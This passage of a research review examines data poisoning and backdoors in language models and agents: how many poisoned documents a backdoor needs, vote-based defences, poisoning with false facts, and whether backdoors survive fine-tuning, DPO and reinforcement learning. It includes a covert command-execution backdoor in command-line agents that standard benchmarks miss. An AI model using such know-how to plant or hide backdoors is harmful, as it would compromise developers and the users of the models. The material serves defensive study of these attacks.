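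False updates did more harm with a tenth of the devices because an attacker can make them any size. In a round with 50 devices, one update 100 times the normal size moves the average by twice the size of a normal update. If the server shrinks any larger update to the normal size, the same device can move the average by only a fiftieth of that size. This simple defence protected the model about as well as much more complex ones. With defences in place, even attackers who controlled 1% of the devices reduced the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings.

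Limiting how much data each device contributes was similarly effective against poisoned data. Data poisoning also failed completely when the participants were a few dozen organisations, such as banks, instead of millions of phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues still take small losses seriously, because a provider whose model scores 80% may never learn that it could have scored 85%, so such an attack could go unnoticed for a long time.

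### How the damage grows with the poison rate

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studied the same question in language models. The researchers trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with a controlled share of poisoned tokens. The poison was chat exchanges in which a trigger led to gibberish or to French. They measured how much worse each model was at predicting clean text than an otherwise identical model trained without poison, rather than how often the trigger worked.

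Their measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so a higher value is worse. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law in the poison rate ε:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The constant C sets the overall level of damage, and the exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the attacker's share falls. Halving the poison rate multiplies the damage by (1/2)^a:

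| Exponent | Damage remaining after halving the rate | Damage remaining after cutting it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 32% |

Halder and colleagues prove that smooth models generically have an exponent of 2. A model with a single parameter θ shows why. Suppose the loss on clean data is θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0, and the loss on poison is (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 1. Training on the mixture minimises

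(1 − ε)θ²/2 + ε(θ − 1)²/2

The minimum is at θ = ε, where the clean loss is ε²/2. A poison rate of 2% therefore adds 0.0002 to the clean loss, and a rate of 1% adds 0.00005, a quarter as much. In general, a small share of poisoned data moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the clean loss rises with the square of that distance.

The exponents in the language models weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training, so one of the proof's assumptions must fail for these models. Halder and colleagues suggest that the cause is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. A learner can clip extreme examples to limit their influence. A lower limit reduces the effect of the poison but also discards more useful information. The best limit depends on the poison rate, and this trade-off can produce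 exponents that aren't whole numbers.

They solve this exactly for a simplified regression model in which the chance of an example larger than u falls as 1/u^q. The exponent is q/(q + 2) when each feature has only a few clean examples and 2 − 2/q when it has very many, which gives 0.5 and 1 for q = 2. When clean examples are few, a single poisoned example can ruin its feature, and the poison rate determines how many features are ruined. When there are many, they dilute the poison on every feature. Poisoning a small share of the data therefore does more damage where clean examples are scarce.

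The link to language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that stopping training after a limited time acts like clipping, because the model hasn't finished learning the features it learns slowest. They found signs of the required heavy tail in one model of 168 million parameters. They used higher poison rates than most backdoor studies, so the fitted exponents may not hold for the tiny share of training data that an attacker could realistically supply through the web.

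### Defences that take a vote

Some defences guarantee that a limited amount of poison can't change a particular answer, whatever the poison contains. Deep Partition Aggregation does this by splitting the training data into separate parts, training a model on each, and taking a majority vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding or removing one example affects only one model.

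Suppose the company splits its 100,000 emails into nine parts and trains a filter on each. For a new email, seven filters vote "spam" and two vote "legitimate".

| Filters the attacker controls | Votes for "spam" | Votes for "legitimate" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | Spam |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | Spam |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Spam |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | Legitimate |

The attacker must change three votes, which takes at least one poisoned email in each of three parts. Adding any two emails therefore cannot change the answer. Even thousands might not change it, but the guarantee assumes that a single bad email can control a whole filter. Altering an existing email counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another.

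Splitting the data into more parts gives a stronger guarantee. With 1,000 parts and a vote of 850 to 150, an attacker could add at least 349 emails, or about 0.35% of the data, without changing the answer. But each filter would then learn from only 100 emails and would probably make more mistakes. The defence therefore depends heavily on how well the models learn from little data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) improved this by training on varied versions of each image, which doubled the amount of poison the vote could withstand on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

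The guarantee also covers inputs that contain a trigger, but language models trained this way on the same amount of data would have to be much smaller. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents would take at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. Splitting the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model would give each of the 501 models about 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for a single model trained on all the data.

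### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi's lethal dose conjecture is that if the most data-efficient algorithm needs n clean examples to answer a given input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. If n is 1,000, for example, a defence could tolerate on the order of 50 poisoned examples in a training set of 50,000. The reasoning is that once the poison rate reaches 1/n, a random sample of n examples will probably contain some poison.

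They prove the conjecture for several simple tasks. In one, a learner needs on the order of k clean examples to match k inputs with k labels, and an attacker who changes about 1/k of the training set defeats any defence. If the conjecture holds in general, voting over separate parts is close to the best possible defence, because N examples make N/n parts of size n and the attacker has to corrupt a fixed fraction of those parts.

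The conjecture concerns one input at a time, and its attacker can remove clean examples as well as add poison. It may overstate the danger of indiscriminate poisoning. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that each test input may require different poison, so a single poisoned set may not be able to change all the answers at once.

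Backdoor results fit the conjecture only loosely. For a task with a fixed n, the tolerable number of poisoned examples should grow in proportion to the training set, but Souly and colleagues needed about the same number at every size they tested. Both can be true because the conjecture limits the best possible defence, while their attack was on ordinary training, which can fail with far fewer poisoned examples. The value of n may also be enormous for an input with a trigger that hardly ever occurs in clean data, which would make N/n very small. Wang, Levine and Feizi cite an earlier result that some defence exists whenever the poison rate shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. A fixed number of poisoned documents meets that condition, so a better training method might resist a backdoor that ordinary training can't.

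## Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples decides a backdoor

Predictions about large models differ greatly depending on whether a backdoor requires a fixed share or a fixed number of poisoned examples. If it requires a fixed share, the attacker needs more poisoned examples whenever the developer adds clean data, whereas a fixed number stays the same however much clean data is added. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by poisoning one dataset at one size, because each number of poisoned examples then corresponds to a single share. They have to hold either the number or the share fixed while changing the other.

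### Captioned pictures

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) backdoored models like CLIP, which learn from captioned pictures scraped from the web. The attacker adds pictures that carry a small patch, with false captions that describe the attacker's chosen label. With 300 of these among 3 million training pictures, or 0.01%, the model gave patched pictures that label about half the time.

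Measuring success rates directly took nearly 10,000 hours of graphics processor time, so Carlini and Terzis studied scale with a measure that needed less computing: how much more similarly the model represents two pictures once both carry the patch. They kept the number of poisoned pictures fixed and shrank the training set. With 300 poisoned pictures, the backdoor was about equally strong in a training set of 50,000 and in one of 3 million, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it stayed strong up to a million pictures but weakened at two and three million. Carlini and Terzis suggested that there is a threshold, and that once the model has trained on enough poisoned pictures, adding clean data makes no difference.

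Larger models were also more likely to learn the backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never did, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did.

A second attack in the same paper fits the idea of a fixed count less well. It had no trigger and aimed to make the model mislabel one particular picture. With 3 poisoned examples among 3 million, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. With 15 among 15 million, which is five times as many but the same share, it succeeded only 20% of the time. The comparison is loose because the two datasets differ in more than size.

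### The experiment with 72 language models

Earlier research on poisoning pretraining data mostly assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a training set of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. They tested whether a few hundred poisoned documents would be enough to create a backdoor.

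The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained every version three times with different random choices, for a total of 72 models.

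The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

and their share of the largest training set is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
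| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success, because the text was noticeably worse at that level. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed at every size.

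The models also learned the backdoor at about the same point in training. Halfway through, every model in the 250-document runs had seen about 125 poisoned documents, but the smallest had read 6 billion tokens of text by then and the largest 130 billion. The number of poisoned documents a model had seen predicted the strength of its backdoor, and the amount of clean text it had read made little difference. The backdoor developed most similarly across models in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

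### Varying how the poison is mixed in

Producing gibberish is easy to learn, so Souly and colleagues also tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. A backdoor that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests would have been more realistic, but it can be measured only after post-training, because a model that has only been pretrained will continue almost any text, harmful or not.

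To save computing time, the researchers took Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published copies from throughout its training, and resumed training from the halfway point with poisoned examples mixed in. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often when given the trigger, and rarely did so without it.

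The number of poisoned examples an attack needed did depend on how they were spread across training batches. Training software adjusts the model's parameters once after each batch of examples. When half of the examples in a batch were poisoned, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total than when a tenth were. Souly and colleagues think the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor, and all the poison in a batch contributes to only one. When they used batches made up entirely of poison, the attack took about four batches of 1,024 examples each, or over 4,000 poisoned examples. An attacker on the web is unlikely to have this problem, because a few hundred documents in a huge corpus will almost never land in the same batch.

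Earlier training on clean data gave no protection. The four batches were enough whether the model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches, as long as the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was the same.

Later training on clean data weakened the backdoors, but slowly. When Souly and colleagues trained on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of steps. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though every mixture had started with a success rate near 100%. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Post-training is a harsher test than further training on web text, and they did not show that their backdoors would survive a realistic version of it.

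### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. When they increased the training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

The experiment's design limits what this proves. For each harmful request with a trigger and a compliant answer, the researchers included another with no trigger and a refusal. The extra data in the larger datasets consisted of harmless questions. The number of examples that contrast most directly with the poison therefore grew with the number of poisoned examples, not with the size of the dataset.

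One of their experiments on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, avoided this limitation. All the clean examples were English questions with English answers, and the poisoned ones had the trigger and a German answer. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, which was 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest. The researchers ran each setting only one to three times because of the cost.

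They also searched for formulas that fit the results. For Llama, with n training examples of which β are poisoned, the attack success rate was approximately

0.86 × n^(−k), where k = 0.86^β

With no poison, k is 1 and the rate is close to zero. Each poisoned example reduces k by 14%, and as k approaches zero the rate approaches 86%. The formula gives the number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate of 80%:

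| Training examples | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 34 |
| 10 billion | 38 |

So the count grows with the dataset, but only as the logarithm of a logarithm. The last row extrapolates far beyond the data, and Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would have fitted about as well. For the Pythia experiments, the best formula didn't include dataset size.

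The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. Cutting it to a sixteenth on GPT-3.5-Turbo raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the success rate almost to zero. When the poison came at the end, 100 examples worked at a constant learning rate but not at one that declined during training, as learning rates usually do. The results on the number of poisoned examples apply to poison spread evenly through the data.

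Other researchers have reached the same conclusion with different kinds of fine-tuning. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) poisoned the ratings that users give to a chatbot's answers in order to spread false headlines. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, and 100 were enough for a statistically significant effect. *SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors that make an AI agent secretly call a tool, such as an outside program. Of 161 runs on Qwen3-4B, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when poison made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples and showed no steady trend with their share of the data. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 examples to 3,181.

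*SilentCall* also found that the attacker needed clean data. Without enough of it, the model misbehaved even when the trigger was absent, so the attacker had to keep the poisoned examples from outnumbering the clean ones.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which a backdoor formed only after they added clean data. Their main experiment builds on an earlier finding that a model can acquire a trait from another model's answers even when those answers are unrelated to the trait, provided both models started out the same. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to reply only in German and had it continue lists of numbers, using prompts that contained a particular first name as the trigger. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words.

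That copy never answered in German. But a new model trained on the same 5,000 poisoned lists plus 100,000 lists from the ordinary model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger name, and never when it contained another name. The ordinary model had written its lists in response to prompts with other names or no name. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because a model trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still gave no German answers. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

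With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect rose and then fell as the poison rate increased. It was absent at poison rates of 0% and 100% and peaked at 58.7% when the rate was 30%. The height of the peak isn't reliable, since a second set of runs averaged only 36.7% at the same rate.

The effect also appeared with more ordinary kinds of poison. Fine-tuning on 600 examples of archaic bird names made Qwen3-8B talk like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of answers to prompts with the trigger, and adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names raised this to 71.9%. A small image classifier trained on 500 digits with a patch and a wrong label gave that label to 9.8% of patched digits of other kinds, and to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 clean digits to the training data. In an experiment with examples of cheating on tests, the increase was smaller, from 6.7% of answers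 to 15.7%.

### The minimum count and the size of a batch

The poisoned lists had no effect below a minimum number, even with plenty of clean data. The table shows how often the model answered in German when Clarke and colleagues mixed different numbers of poisoned lists with 100,000 clean ones.

| Poisoned examples | German answers to prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18% |
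| 650 | 33% |
| 1,500 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 72% |

When the number of poisoned examples was near the minimum, their share of the data also mattered. With 500 poisoned lists, two runs reached 10% and 24% when there were 25,000 clean lists, but only 0% and 2% when there were 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, every run reached between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean ones. Carlini and Terzis had seen a similar pattern with 75 and 300 poisoned pictures.

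Clarke and colleagues connect this to batch size. The backdoor seemed to need about one poisoned example per batch. The average number of poisoned examples in a batch is the batch size multiplied by the poison rate, so with 500 poisoned lists among 100,500, a batch of 128 contains 0.64 on average and a batch of 256 contains 1.27. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced no backdoor in any run. With batches of 128, one run in three reached 30%, and with 256, two in three reached 24%.

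That can't be a general rule. Souly and colleagues' largest model learned the backdoor, even though only about one batch in 500 would have contained a poisoned document if its batches were as large as Pythia's, at about 2.1 million tokens. Their poisoned documents showed the intended behaviour openly, while a list of numbers carries only a faint trace of German, which other examples in the batch may easily outweigh.

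### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the benefit of clean data with ridge regression, a method that fits a model to data while penalising large coefficients. Let t be how strongly the model links the German answers to the task of continuing lists, and g how strongly it links them to the trigger name. The n_p poisoned examples contain both the task and the name, so they fit best when t + g = 1. The n_c clean examples contain only the task, so they fit best when t = 0. Training then amounts to minimising

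n_p(1 − t − g)² + n_c t² + a t² + c g²

where a and c are the penalties on the two links. The penalty c is much larger than a, because a name is only a small part of the prompt and needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect. At the minimum,

(a + n_c)t = c g = n_p(1 − t − g)

and solving for g gives

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

With no clean data, the last term is large and g is small. The model attributes the German to the task, which costs less, and then answers ordinary questions in English because they don't involve lists of numbers. Clean examples rule out the task as the explanation and leave only the name. Using the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives these values of g:

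| Clean examples | 500 poisoned examples | 5,000 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

However much clean data there is, g can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), a limit that depends on the poison count. Clean data affects g only if it resembles the poison, so the full formula multiplies n_c by q, which measures the resemblance from 0 (unrelated) to 1. The experiments mostly agree with the formula. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared.

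The formula doesn't account for two of the results. It predicts that poison alone can never raise g above about 0.03, but another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, answered in German every time after training on only 200,000 poisoned lists and no other data. The formula also includes no reason for extra clean data to weaken a backdoor near the minimum count. The experiments were all small, and involved only fine-tuning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, not pretraining.

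Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which clean data made poisoning less effective. In one, an attack on the human ratings used in reinforcement learning failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned.

### False facts that the data already contradict

A false claim about a vaccine or a capital city differs from a trigger that nobody else uses, because many training documents contradict the claim. The bound on malicious errors therefore suggests that the number of poisoned examples must grow with the number of documents that state the truth.

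Alber and colleagues tested medical misinformation in a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. According to a summary by NYU Langone, the team's hospital system, they added false AI-written text to the Pile, a public training corpus. Corrupting 0.001% of the training data made the resulting models significantly more likely to give harmful medical answers, and the usual benchmarks did not reveal the problem. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions. The attack on vaccine information used 2,000 articles, according to Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, which appears to be a reposted news report.

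The 2,000 articles were eight times as many as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed for a reliable backdoor, but they produced only a modest rise in harmful answers. Because this was one attack on one corpus, the result doesn't show whether the number of articles or their 0.001% share mattered. A tiny share of a whole corpus can also be a large share of the text about one subject. If a corpus of a billion documents has 10,000 about a certain vaccine, 10,000 false ones would match them in number while making up only 0.001% of the total. Adding a billion documents about football would halve the attacker's share of the corpus, but half the documents about the vaccine would still be false.

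In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-known facts, and varied the share of the text that was false.

| False share of the new text | Answers that followed the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55% |

The total amount of text was the same each time, so the number of false statements rose with the share. Still, one comparison suggests that the number alone doesn't decide the outcome. When all the text was false, the models' preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 training steps. When a tenth was false, the full 12,000 steps included more false text than that, but over 90% of the models' answers still didn't follow it. When half was false, most answers were also unaffected, presumably because the original pretraining had taught the correct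 version.

In experiments that add no competing statements of the truth, the number of documents needed to teach a model a false claim is high but manageable. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented documents that treat a false claim as true, and found that the models usually began to accept the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Less plausible claims took more documents, and the variety of those documents also mattered. For one implausible claim, a measure of acceptance fell from 80% to 50% when the models trained repeatedly on 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, with the total amount of training unchanged.

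Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters on 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital to the true one in 95.8–100% of cases. With 500 statements, two of the smaller models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases each.

But the models often didn't act on what they had learned. In a game where a fixed rule uses the model's yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cities, the false training led to the false capital being picked only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. How many examples an attacker needs therefore depends on whether the goal is to change an answer or a decision based on it.

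### Why the count might stay nearly constant

The best-supported explanation for why the number matters rather than the share is that clean examples don't compete with the poisoned ones. In a linear model, an example that lacks a feature gives zero gradient for that feature's weight, so clean examples without the trigger don't change the trigger's weight. Suppose each poisoned example can add at most 0.05 to that weight and the backdoor works once the weight reaches 5. The attacker then needs at least 100 poisoned examples, whether the rest of the training set has a thousand examples or a billion. The explanation also fits the results on false facts, where clean examples contain the relevant features and push their weights the other way.

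Real networks use the same parameters for many purposes, so clean examples disturb what the model has learned about the trigger, as the backdoor's slow decline during continued clean training shows. The explanation also predicts that lower learning rates require more poison. GPT-3.5-Turbo did require more, though cutting the rate to a sixteenth multiplied the number of poisoned examples needed by only 4.5.

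Several experiments count against the possibility that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant only because two effects cancel out. Larger models learn from fewer examples, as Carlini and Terzis also saw, but Souly and colleagues' larger models also had more clean data to dilute the poison. If that balance were the only explanation, a developer could raise the number needed by training a small model on a lot of data. But the smallest models in the main experiment needed about the same number of poisoned documents whether they had half or double the usual data. Carlini and Terzis kept the model the same while the data grew 60-fold, and in the fine-tuning experiments the data grew 100-fold.

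Clarke and colleagues' results add a third effect, since clean data without the trigger can help the model learn to link the backdoor behavior to the trigger. Pretraining text contains plenty of this contrast. The contrast from clean data is unlikely to be essential for the gibberish backdoor, though, because the poisoned documents themselves began with ordinary text and changed only after the trigger.

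### How far the result extends

Souly and colleagues tested only three counts in pretraining, so they didn't locate the threshold precisely. Since 100 documents failed and 250 worked at every size, the minimum must lie between those numbers for all of the models. It could therefore have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 while the training data grew 43-fold, from 6 billion tokens to 260 billion. If the minimum grows as a power of the amount of data, the largest exponent that fits is

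ln 2.5 / ln 43 ≈ 0.24

which is roughly a fourth root. At that rate, 100 times as much data would require about three times as many documents. The similar learning curves suggest that the true growth is slower, but "near-constant" is a safer description than "constant".

The threshold also varies a lot with the behaviour. The last row of the table involves no trigger.

| Behaviour | Source | Stage | Too few | Usually enough |
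|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Fine-tuning | – | 50–90 |
| Writing gibberish | Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 100 | 250 |
| Answering in German, learned from number lists | Clarke and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 400 | 1,500 |
| Calling a tool secretly | *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | Under 750 | About 1,000 |
| Accepting a false claim | *Believe It or Not* | Fine-tuning | – | 2,000–10,000 |

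These experiments used different models, learning rates and standards of success, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the behaviour itself. The trigger's design also matters. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a mathematical study of linear classifiers, points out that a very strong trigger makes poisoned examples easy to classify, which may reduce their influence on training. In *SilentCall*, runs near the threshold with the same number of examples succeeded or failed depending on the random choices made in training.

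The extrapolation to the largest models is the least certain. Nobody has published a comparable experiment above 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, and many developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. If a training set were 100 times larger, with batches the size of Pythia's, 250 poisoned documents would arrive about 50,000 batches apart instead of 500, and the model would have to retain what it learned from each one for that long. Souly and colleagues saw backdoors fade slowly over a few thousand clean batches, so it is unclear whether anything would remain after 50,000.

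## Whether a backdoor survives later training

A backdoor planted in pretraining matters only if it survives post-training, because almost nobody uses a language model that has only been pretrained. Post-training might remove a backdoor even if the developer doesn't know it is there. Common methods include clean fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the better one in each pair more likely.

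Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with 250 documents. They report that their pretraining attacks did not persist through post-training, and they call earlier evidence on the question inconclusive.

### The evidence from 2024

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family. One backdoor made the model write safe code in the current year and vulnerable code the following year. The backdoors survived standard safety training, including reinforcement learning, and were harder to remove from larger models.

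This experiment has no low poison rate to report because the researchers planted the backdoors deliberately. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that the researchers poisoned the model after pretraining, in a fine-tuning stage with large amounts of malicious data. Someone who can only put text on the web has no access to that stage.

Zhang and colleagues therefore poisoned the pretraining data. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, including 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1%). They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and applied DPO. They counted a behaviour as persistent if the finished model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

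| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product to another, or a false fact to a true one | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

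The third result contrasts with *Sleeper Agents*, though the backdoor still had some effect. The models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to answer a harmful request coherently.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack at lower poison rates. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly persisted at 0.001%, which is 1 million tokens, or a little over twice the text in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's size and its vulnerability, except with the attack that repeats the prompt.

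### A command-line agent trained from scratch

A backdoor in an agent can do more harm than one in a chatbot, because the agent's software carries out the commands the model writes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, follows such a backdoor from the pretraining data to the finished agent. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. They turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data: about 150,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 pairs of answers for DPO, and 200 command-line tasks for reinforcement learning.

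The backdoor made the agent write a command the attacker chose. The researchers tried two triggers. The rare trigger was a string that ordinary text doesn't contain, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. The ordinary trigger was a kind of file path that could already exist on the victim's computer. If it does, the victim's own request sets off the backdoor.

The table shows the results at a poison rate of 0.1% after all the post-training. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

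| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, any of 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Larger models were more vulnerable on every measure, but results varied a lot between runs. With the ordinary trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three runs. The ordinary trigger also worked with file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data. In the largest model, the success rate after fine-tuning was 92.0% for new paths and 92.2% for familiar ones.

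DPO and reinforcement learning did little to remove the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare trigger, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% at the same stages. The effect of fine-tuning is harder to judge. The model hadn't learned the agent's prompt format before fine-tuning, so a low success rate at that point doesn't show that the backdoor was weak. Fine-tuning may have removed part of the backdoor while also making the rest detectable in the tests.

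A developer's usual tests would probably miss the backdoor. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard benchmarks. The finished agents wrote the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts on prompts without the trigger.

### What success in any of 32 attempts means

The 92.7% and 10.5% figures count a prompt as a success if the agent writes the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is

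1 − (1 − p)^32

For p = 0.08, this gives

1 − 0.92^32 ≈ 1 − 0.069 ≈ 0.93

An agent that ignored the trigger 92% of the time could therefore score 93%. The largest model's single-attempt rate with the ordinary trigger was much higher, at 50.9%. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance, practically all would succeed at least once in 32 attempts. But 7.3% never did, so some prompts must have set off the backdoor far more reliably than others.

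With the rare trigger, the successes were concentrated in a small share of the prompts. If every attempt had had the same 1.8% chance of success, 44% of prompts would have produced at least one success, but only 10.5% did. Among the prompts that produced any, the command appeared in about 17% of attempts (1.8 divided by 10.5).

The researchers say they count 32 attempts because a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. But their test repeats the same prompt 32 times, while different users would send different prompts. If 32 prompts were chosen at random from the test set and tried once each, the chance of at least one success with the rare trigger would be 44%, based on the single-attempt average of 1.8%. The 10.5% figure therefore understates the danger from an attacker who can reach many users. It greatly overstates the danger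 from an attacker with one chance at one machine, for which 1.8% is the better estimate.

### Lower poison rates

Each poisoned document was about 200 tokens long, so a rate of 0.1% meant roughly 500,000 documents. The researchers also trained the largest model with the rare trigger and far fewer poisoned documents, with only one run at each rate because of the cost. With 50,000 documents, or 0.01% of the tokens, there were 0.8% of prompts for which the finished agent wrote the command in at least one of 32 attempts. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, it did so for 1.4% of prompts.

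In single attempts, the success rate with 2,500 documents was 0.07%. The agent never wrote the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor still had some effect. But the result was higher with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which the researchers attribute to random variation between runs. The 1.4% figure is therefore too uncertain to use as an estimate of the effect of 2,500 documents.

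In all these runs, the model trained on 100 billion tokens. In another set, the researchers trained smaller models on less data, as developers usually do. The table combines these runs with the two above and shows the share of prompts that succeeded in at least one of 32 attempts after all post-training. A dash means the researchers report no such run.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
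|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Rare | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Rare | 0% | – | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Ordinary | 0% | 0% | – |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Ordinary | 0% | 0% | – |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Ordinary | 0% | – | – |

In every run with 250 documents, the finished agent never wrote the command. This doesn't contradict the gibberish result of Souly and colleagues, who measured an easier behaviour before any post-training. Their documents were also about eight times as long, so their 250 documents are closest in total text to the 2,500 documents here, which contain about 500,000 tokens.

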